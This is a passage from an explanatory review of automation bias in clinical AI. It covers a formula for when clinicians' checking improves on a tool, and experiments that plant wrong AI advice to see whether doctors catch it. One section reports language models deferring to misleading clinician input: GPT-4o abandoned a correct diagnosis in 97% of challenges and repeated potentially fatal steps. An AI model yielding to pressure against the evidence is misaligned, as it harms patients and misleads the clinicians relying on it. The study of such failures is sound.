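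A correction counts towards *d* only if the clinician notices the error and knows the right answer. Replacing one wrong plan with another doesn't count. Concentration alone therefore can't guarantee a high *d*. Sánchez cites evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do.

The tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the decision stays right in all of these except the ones the clinician spoils, which leaves *a*(1 − *f*). The tool is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the clinician rescues a share *d* of those. Adding the two gives:

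**final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d***

Using the tool alone gives an accuracy of *a*. In surgery, that means carrying out every plan as generated. Checking does better when the rescued cases outnumber the spoiled ones, so (1 − *a*)*d* has to be greater than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is:

***d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)**

The right-hand side is the tool's ratio of correct to wrong outputs. If that ratio is nine to one, the clinician has nine chances to spoil a correct output for each chance to fix a wrong one. Her checking therefore improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one.

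A clinician who approves every recommendation has *d* and *f* both equal to zero, so her final accuracy equals the tool's. One who ignores the tool has her own unaided accuracy. Checking can be more accurate than either, but only if she doubts the tool mainly when it is wrong.

The two cases below use invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 invented cases | Tool right in 90% | Tool right in 98% |
|---|---|---|
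| Chance of fixing a wrong output (*d*) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of spoiling a right output (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wrong outputs that the clinician fixes | 40 of 100 | 4 of 20 |
| Right outputs that the clinician spoils | 18 of 900 | 19.6 of 980 |
| *d*/*f*, and the value it must exceed | 20, must exceed 9 | 10, must exceed 49 |
| Final accuracy | 0.922 | 0.964 |

Checking raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.922 with the weaker tool but lowers it from 0.98 to 0.964 with the better one, even though the clinician changes right answers to wrong ones at the same low rate with both.

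The lower *d* in the second case reflects the idea that people catch fewer errors when errors are rare, but it doesn't cause the loss. If the clinician still fixed 40% of wrong outputs, final accuracy would be only 0.968. If she fixed all of them, it would be 0.9804, barely better than using the tool unchecked. With a tool this accurate, whether checking helps depends almost entirely on how rarely she changes a right answer to a wrong one. At a *d* of 0.20, checking lowers accuracy if she does so more than once in every 245 right answers.

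### Two errors a year

A surgeon who plans 100 operations a year with a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases will see two wrong plans a year on average, with a 13% chance of seeing none in a given year. With the *d* and *f* of the second case, she would correct one wrong plan every two and a half years and spoil about two good ones every year.

She has almost no way to find this out from her own work. In ten years she would get about 20 wrong plans, and she would know about only some of them. She would also struggle to notice if the tool got worse, because even a doubled error rate would mean only four wrong plans a year. Sánchez describes a sepsis-prediction model, already in use at hospitals, that scored 0.63 when researchers tested it on outside data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinicians had not detected the problem in routine use.

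Rare errors also make the surgeon's doubts less reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of wrong plans and only 5% of right ones look odd to her. Out of 1,000 plans from the better tool, 12 of the 20 wrong plans and 49 of the 980 right ones would look odd. About four in five of her doubts would be mistaken, although she is quite good at telling wrong plans from right ones. If she replaced every plan that looked odd, she would often replace a good one, but if she measured again instead, she would have to examine only 61 plans closely, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

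Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. She suggested using simulators to practise for unlikely events, but warned against making the real machine fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Surgeons could likewise practise on past scans with planted errors, and see more wrong plans in an afternoon than in several years of work.

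### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights every error equally, but a cup that is one size too large may do no harm, while one placed at a dangerous angle can cause a dislocation. If each error the clinician fixes would have done *H* units of harm on average, and each error she introduces does *h*, then checking reduces total harm when *d*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*h*/*H*). In the second invented case, checking would be worthwhile if the errors she fixed were at least five times as harmful as the ones she introduced. That is quite possible in surgery if surgeons catch the dangerous plans and otherwise make only small changes based on preference. Some of those changes may count as errors only because the study accepts a single correct size when two would be acceptable.

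The effect of checking also varies between patients, which the averages don't show. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 plans in the second case are for hips with dysplasia, and that 12 of the tool's 20 errors are among them. If *d* and *f* stay the same, the surgeon would fix 2.4 of these difficult plans and spoil 1.8, a small gain. In the other 900, she would fix 1.6 and spoil nearly 18. She would therefore do best to check only the plans for dysplastic hips.

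This policy requires someone to decide which cases are ordinary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that this is a high-stakes clinical decision, and gives the example of a patient who seems to have simple pneumonia but has a clot in the lung. Sorting hips is easier because dysplasia shows up on a scan. The surgeon's *d* may also be lower in difficult cases, because what makes a case hard for the software can make it hard for her too. O'Keeffe notes that AI tools for gallbladder surgery have had the least testing on inflamed, scarred gallbladders, where surgeons most need help.

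A clinician's *d* and *f* can change with the tool's track record, the time available, and whether she sees the tool's answer before forming her own. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may make participants more watchful, so the catch rates it measures could be higher than clinicians would achieve with a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases.

Whether a clinician using the tool does better than the tool alone is also a different question from whether she does better than she would unaided. In the first invented case, the surgeon's checking improves the tool's answers, but her accuracy drops from 95% unaided to 92.2% with the tool. In the second, a surgeon who would be right 90% of the time unaided reaches 96.4% with the tool, even though her checking makes its answers worse. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observed in *Automation bias* that most research finds better overall performance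 when clinicians have decision support. That doesn't show that their checking adds anything, because the whole improvement could come from the tool.

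## Experiments with wrong advice: how often clinicians catch it

The chance that a clinician corrects a tool's error (*d* in the accuracy formula) is hard to estimate from hospital records because usually nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore take cases with known answers, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and count how often clinicians still reach the right answer.

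### Choosing a comparison

How often clinicians repeat a tool's mistakes is hard to interpret by itself, since they also make mistakes without a tool. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians held mock consultations while a language model suggested diagnoses. When the model was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% when the suggestion was hidden. Seeing the suggestion did some harm, but most of the shared mistakes would probably have happened anyway. The errors seem to have been the model's own rather than planted by researchers, and they presumably fell on cases that are hard for doctors too.

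Several of the experiments below have no unassisted baseline. They compare clinicians' performance with wrong advice to their performance with right advice, so the difference includes both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice.

Scoring rules also differ. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents read breast images, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the tool's wrong suggestion. That rule leaves out residents who give a different wrong answer, so accuracy on the wrongly advised cases (*d*) is more useful.

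### Wrong suggestions on scans

Sánchez regards a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The product didn't exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

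When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

Someone who accepted every suggestion in the 40 test cases would have scored 70%. Putting the radiologists' rates into the formula gives about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced group. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions they were checking, by about one percentage point. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements between neighbouring categories, which would make all three groups look worse than they were.

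Dratsch and colleagues tested commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This comparison is stronger than the one in the mammogram experiment because the same people read the same cases both with and without AI. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that misleading prompts affected how they searched as well as how they judged what they saw. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the set.

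In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery). The AI marked some harmless variations, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. The table shows the results alongside those from the mammograms.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
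|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Same brain scans, with a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The false marks strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but did not change the very experienced readers' results. Each figure in the last two rows is based on only 30 readings. The nine readers were split into three groups, so one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the difference.

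### When only the outcomes can expose the error

A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, but some recommendations can't be checked this way. If a program labels a patient as likely to respond to a drug, the only way to test the label may be to track patients' outcomes over time.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system's labels for patients' sensitivity to a drug were wrong. They recruited doctors through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second after excluding those who failed attention checks. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug not yet proven effective. The AI system had supposedly classified each patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to it.

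Each doctor saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Patients in the two groups recovered at the same rates, so the labels carried no information. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

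| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
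| Effect size, treatment | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Effect size, rating | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Each effect size is the average gap between the two labels divided by how much that gap varied from doctor to doctor. All four are fairly large, and none is plausibly due to chance.

In the first experiment, the doctors' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the "lowly sensitive" group but too high for the other group. Yet they withheld the drug from nearly half the patients labelled "lowly sensitive", although it raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. At those rates, the label led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor among the 30 patients who carried it.

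The doctors' own decisions also made the label look right. Because doctors gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, a typical doctor would have seen about 19 of those 30 recover and only 14 of the others. To discover that this caused the difference, a doctor had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group. But a typical doctor treated 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others, so about a third of doctors would see the two rates differ by 14 points or more through luck alone. A doctor who began with reasonable trust in the label could have finished the session without a strong reason to drop it.

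In the second experiment, treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. A doctor who saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients had enough evidence to rule out an effect anywhere near the ratings of 47 and 68, so noise doesn't explain those ratings. Vinas and colleagues attribute them to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because they often give it and patients often get better. Doctors who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly, with a correlation of 0.23 for the "highly sensitive" group and 0.57 for the other.

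Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI system may have been sensible. Doctors learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only for a strong reason. Here they knew nothing about the disease, which was invented, and nobody told them whether the system had been tested. This is a fair defence of following the label, but a weaker defence of believing that the drug worked, since the instructions had said that its effectiveness was unproven.

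Neither experiment included a group without labels or a group whose labels came from a person, so the results don't show that AI labels influence doctors more than a person's labels would. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels not presented as AI output. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

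### Planted errors in language-model advice

Language models give advice in prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on such models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

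Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

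These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice got the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where ChatGPT's advice was wrong. That is much better than the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. But the figure overstates how often doctors catch wrong advice, because they didn't have to use the tool, and those who never opened the advice had no error to catch. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

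The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, but gave the flawed recommendations to all 72 doctors to test a remedy.

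Beginners fare worse. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to answer 25 multiple-choice questions with no AI help, with correct AI explanations, or with plausible but misleading ones. The questions were based on cases from the US medical licensing examination. The misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy compared with no help. The correct explanations didn't significantly raise it, even though the researchers had rigorously verified them, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*.

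Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm novices more strongly and reliably than true ones help them. The harm is well supported, but the lack of benefit is less certain because a modest improvement could easily go undetected in groups of roughly 37 students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) does report a benefit in a pilot with students who hadn't yet started clinical placements, mostly where their unaided accuracy was weakest. But those students didn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful either, and novices who know too little to answer a question alone will often know too little to judge an explanation of it.

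How a model presents its answer also seems to affect how often clinicians catch its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports how often physicians followed a language model's wrong diagnosis in radiology cases. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases when the model gave its standard answer, and in 30% when it also set out its reasoning step by step. When the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, they adopted its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Perhaps the list made the model look thorough instead of prompting physicians to weigh alternatives, or perhaps it left out the right answer and physicians didn't look beyond it.

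### When experience helps

Experience clearly helped in the scan experiments, and a large dermatology study suggests that it can protect physicians almost completely. Xu and colleagues gave laypeople and primary care clinicians AI help in diagnosing skin disease. Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that laypeople's accuracy dropped by about 21% when the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer. Physicians' accuracy held steady under the same bad advice, and those with more clinical experience were more resilient.

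The physicians did use the tool's advice. According to a DHInsights report on the study, their diagnostic accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% with an explanation added, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. As a verifier must, they benefited from the advice without adopting its mistakes.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues also relied more on correct than on incorrect AI advice, and relied rather little on AI overall. In the paper's own vignette study, a pilot in which most participants were nurses, clinicians accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

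Experience seems to help clinicians catch wrong AI advice when it gives them their own answer for the case at hand, so seniority alone may not show who can be left to check AI. The doctors in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues had 13 and 11 years of experience on average, but they were misled by the labels much as members of the public had been, because their experience had nothing to do with the invented disease. A very experienced reader of brain scans, by contrast, recognises that the funnel shape the AI has marked is harmless, and can compare her own answer with the tool's.

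Experience gives clinicians only partial protection against wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still got more than half of the wrongly advised cases wrong. The vignette pilot cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which substantial numbers of radiologists, as well as less expert physicians, repeatedly followed incorrect advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography (the taking and initial reading of X-rays), qualified staff were more accurate than students in every condition, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The study didn't separate newly qualified radiographers from experienced ones, which may have hidden an effect of experience.

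The dermatology and mammogram results are hard to fully reconcile. One possible reason they differ is that the radiologists were choosing a category on a graded scale. A suggestion one step away from their own choice would rarely look absurd, whereas the wrong name for a rash might. The mammogram experiment also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the advice just before the errors started. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation by giving the same clinicians both kinds of task.

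### Whether doubt arrives in time

Clinicians are more likely to investigate a wrong recommendation if they feel unsure about it. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could not use their confidence to tell when they might be wrong. With explanations from a language model, the confidence of physicians in the dermatology study matched their correctness more closely.

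Labeling advice as coming from AI can by itself make specialists more confident. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labeled as coming from AI rather than from a person. The label made almost no difference for physicians in internal and emergency medicine. The effect is small, but it appeared in the experts, the group one would want to check the advice.

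AI can also make clinicians more confident without changing what they decide. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who rated mammograms, then reviewed them again with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their rating changed in 9.7%. Taking a second look may have caused some of these changes, since no group reread the images without AI.

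Clinicians don't always act on their doubts. Participants in the vignette pilot trusted the wrong recommendations less on average than the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had more positive attitudes to AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more than sceptical doctors did. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool will therefore learn little about how often they follow it.

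### What would change in a real clinic

These experiments differ from clinical work in several ways, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

The AI error rates in these experiments are far too high to represent practice. In the mammogram test 30% of the suggestions were wrong, in the Pakistani trial half were wrong, and in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues all the labels were worthless. Frequent errors probably make participants more watchful than they would be in practice, but they also exaggerate the total harm. If inexperienced radiologists used a tool that was wrong in 2% of cases, and followed its errors as often as in the mammogram test, their overall accuracy would be only about 1.2 percentage points lower than with a tool that was never wrong.

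*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* tested a real tool on an ordinary run of patients. Residents read children's X-rays with and without the software, which led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandon a right one in 1.5%. Helpful changes were therefore almost three times as common as harmful ones.

Researchers can also plant errors in easy cases that nearly every clinician would have got right alone, which makes the advice look more damaging than a real tool's errors would be. Real errors are more likely to occur in difficult cases, like those in the mock consultations where physicians often reached the model's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. Clinicians would catch fewer of these errors, but fewer of the missed ones would change a diagnosis that would otherwise have been right.

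The effect of using an invented tool is harder to predict. Clinicians may trust a tool that has worked well for a year more than one that has given them ten correct suggestions, and so check it less. But after a year they may also know its weak points, such as scans with metal in them. The labels in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues offered nothing to inspect, and errors should be easier to catch when a tool shows its measurements. Participants also saw the AI's label before they decided, as users of many real tools do, so the results may not apply to clinicians who commit to an answer first.

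Participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. This probably makes them less thorough than they would be at work, so the experiments would understate how many errors clinicians catch. But participants also usually have fewer interruptions and no queue of patients. The limited evidence from real care is mixed. In the electrocardiogram study that *Black Box Warning* summarises, clinicians accepted the computer's false label in a quarter of cases, a lower rate than in most of these experiments.

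*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in routine care, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had helped with the consultation, and did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, the notes would look alike whether or not anyone had copied. The comparison also can't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

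Online recruitment mostly makes clinicians look worse at catching wrong advice. Vinas and colleagues relied on participants' own word that they were doctors. The public had behaved the same way in the earlier study, so any impostors would have pulled the results towards the finding that doctors are no better than the public. Inattentive participants would also tend to go along with the label, though the researchers excluded the 15 of 120 recruits who failed an attention check in the first experiment. In the radiography study, participants used their own devices and couldn't go back to an earlier image, and the researchers blame these conditions for the low accuracy. Someone who can't see an X-ray clearly on a laptop has good reason to rely on the software, but might well overrule it when using a hospital monitor.

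## Experiments that change how the checking is done

Clinicians miss many wrong AI recommendations, but hospitals can choose how clinicians receive the tool's advice. A hospital can hide the tool's answer until the clinician has given their own, set the tool to give no answer in some cases, add explanations, or train its staff. Researchers have tested all four approaches, mostly in small experiments with written cases.

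### Which answer comes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to offer its own diagnoses and criticise the physician's. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the program and saw its answer before writing their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians wrote an answer using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, pasted it in with the case, and could then revise their answer.

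Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the clinician-first group 82%. The trial's figure of 75% for physicians without AI is the clinician-first group's average before they saw the AI's answer, so their improvement includes anything they would have gained from looking at the case again. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) has the same weakness, because its 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then diagnosed the same cases with AI help later that day.

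The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and the 8.9-point difference was one of several comparisons. Still, there was no evidence that seeing the AI's answer first lowered average performance.

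That doesn't mean the AI-first physicians were better at checking. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician who copied its answers would have scored higher than either group. When a tool is more accurate than its user, deferring to it more will tend to raise the user's average, even if she is judging less for herself.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool is right in 88 of 100 cases and a clinician in 75, and that their errors are unrelated. Suppose also that when only one of them is right, she adopts the tool's answer 90% of the time if she saw it first and 70% if she had already committed to her own.

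| Per 100 invented cases | Cases | Right decisions, AI-first | Right decisions, clinician-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at the start | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Only the tool right | 22 | 19.8 | 15.4 |
| Only the clinician right | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Neither right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86.7 | 84.1 |

Showing the AI's answer first gives higher overall accuracy, but the clinician then corrects only about one of the tool's 12 errors, compared with nearly three when she answers first. A hospital that audited average accuracy would prefer the AI-first order, and would then lose more accuracy if the tool got worse. It would also have no record of what its clinicians would have decided alone, so it could not tell whether their judgement was declining.

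The trial can't show whether its physicians behaved like this, because the researchers planted no errors for them to catch. In the clinician-first group, seeing the AI's answer raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83.

### When the tool withholds its answer

Another option is selective prediction, in which the software hides outputs that are likely to be wrong and the clinician decides without them. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that she will then decide as she would have without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

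The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them, or none, so the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. They worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was likely to mislead. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

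The results below cover only the predictions that the model usually got wrong.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the patient didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce undertreatment. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model gives heart failure a high score but withholds its prediction for pneumonia. The clinician sees one likely cause, treats it, and gives no antibiotics. Omission errors like this were about as common when the tool withheld a prediction for a condition as when it wrongly rated the condition unlikely.

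Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the tool showed no score for a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. If so, they should also have given less unnecessary treatment than they did without AI, but they didn't. The researchers also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily.

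The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Only about one in nine of the hidden predictions was correct. A hospital's software wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and still show some wrong ones. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the researchers tested both AI groups for significance only against the cases without AI, not against each other. Everyone did those cases first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison.

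Clinicians who had used decision support at work before seemed to cope better when the tool deferred. Their rate of undertreatment was 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with such tools may not be the reason.

For pneumonia, this could be a bad tradeoff, because delaying antibiotics may do more harm than giving them unnecessarily. The danger is probably smaller when the clinician has to supply what was left out. For example, if planning software left out the cup size, a surgeon would have to choose one.

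### When the clinician influences the tool

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Having the clinician answer first keeps the tool from influencing her, but her answer can then influence the tool's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the program was instructed to ignore the physician's answer while forming its own. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A physician who sees her whole list repeated will naturally take it as confirmation, though the program may only have copied it.

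In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with simulated clinicians. They gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and then with notes from a clinician who had missed it.

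On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes, though they could have copied it from them. The misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to almost 30 points for GPT-4o. The misleading notes also included harmful next steps. Across 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

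The researchers then had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o always switched when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Persuading GPT-4o was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6–7% when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement was better evidence that the clinician was right, but it rejected most of the correct arguments.

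With the misleading notes, GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis in 65.1% of runs, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. Adding a brief warning that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning reversed this drop, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

A more direct solution would be to run the tool on the case before the clinician types anything, and to hide its answer until she has recorded hers. Neither answer could then influence the other. A hospital could also see how often the two answers differed and which turned out to be right.

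Hiding the clinician's opinion isn't enough if she also chooses the tool's input. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 operators in Copenhagen scanned the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. The operators were eight medical students, three first-year registrars (doctors training as specialists) and nine senior registrars. For each patient, the operator assessed the lump, froze the picture that showed it best, ran S-Detect on it, and then assessed the lump again. S-Detect is a Samsung program that labels lumps "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant".

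S-Detect was right 71% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% (two of five patients) to 100% depending on the operator. Every operator used the same machine for a given patient, so the differences came mainly from the pictures and how operators marked the lump on them.

The range doesn't prove that some operators were consistently better at using the tool, because 20 operators could easily have produced a similar range if chance alone had decided whose pictures worked for each patient. Accuracy also varied by patient, from 15% to 100%. S-Detect was no more accurate for senior registrars than for students. But an operator can't rely on the program's average accuracy, because its answer depends on the picture she has just taken.

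The 15% was for the only patient with cancer. An operator who failed to capture the suspicious features of that lump might call it benign, and the program, using the same picture, might do the same. Shared errors like this make agreement weaker evidence. Suppose an operator and a program each get 20% of cases wrong on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 4% of cases, and about one in 17 of their agreements will be mistaken. If poor pictures cause both to be wrong in 12% of cases, one in seven of their agreements will be mistaken, even though each still gets only 20% of cases wrong.

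*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes experiments in which clinicians read stored images from experiments with live scanning, where the operator chooses the images. A study that gives every reader the same good image can't detect problems with how operators choose them.

S-Detect didn't improve biopsy decisions. Operators agreed with the experts' recommendation in 69.8% of cases before using it and 69.3% after. They changed their decision in 11 cases, seven times for the worse, and students and first-year registrars made ten of the 11 changes. One problem may be that S-Detect assesses whether a lump looks benign, not whether it needs a biopsy. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, although three of those four lumps were benign. A correct "possibly benign" could lead an operator to skip a biopsy that the guidelines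 called for.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations seem to make people follow advice more often without making them much better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of data, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. As with the AI-first order, accuracy can rise simply because people defer more to a tool that is usually right.

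*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from research on clinicians that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight they give to AI advice, but not necessarily how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A planning program that shows where it measured the hip socket might meet that condition, since a surgeon can check the two end points at a glance. A paragraph on why the cup suits the patient might take at least as much effort to check as choosing the cup unaided.

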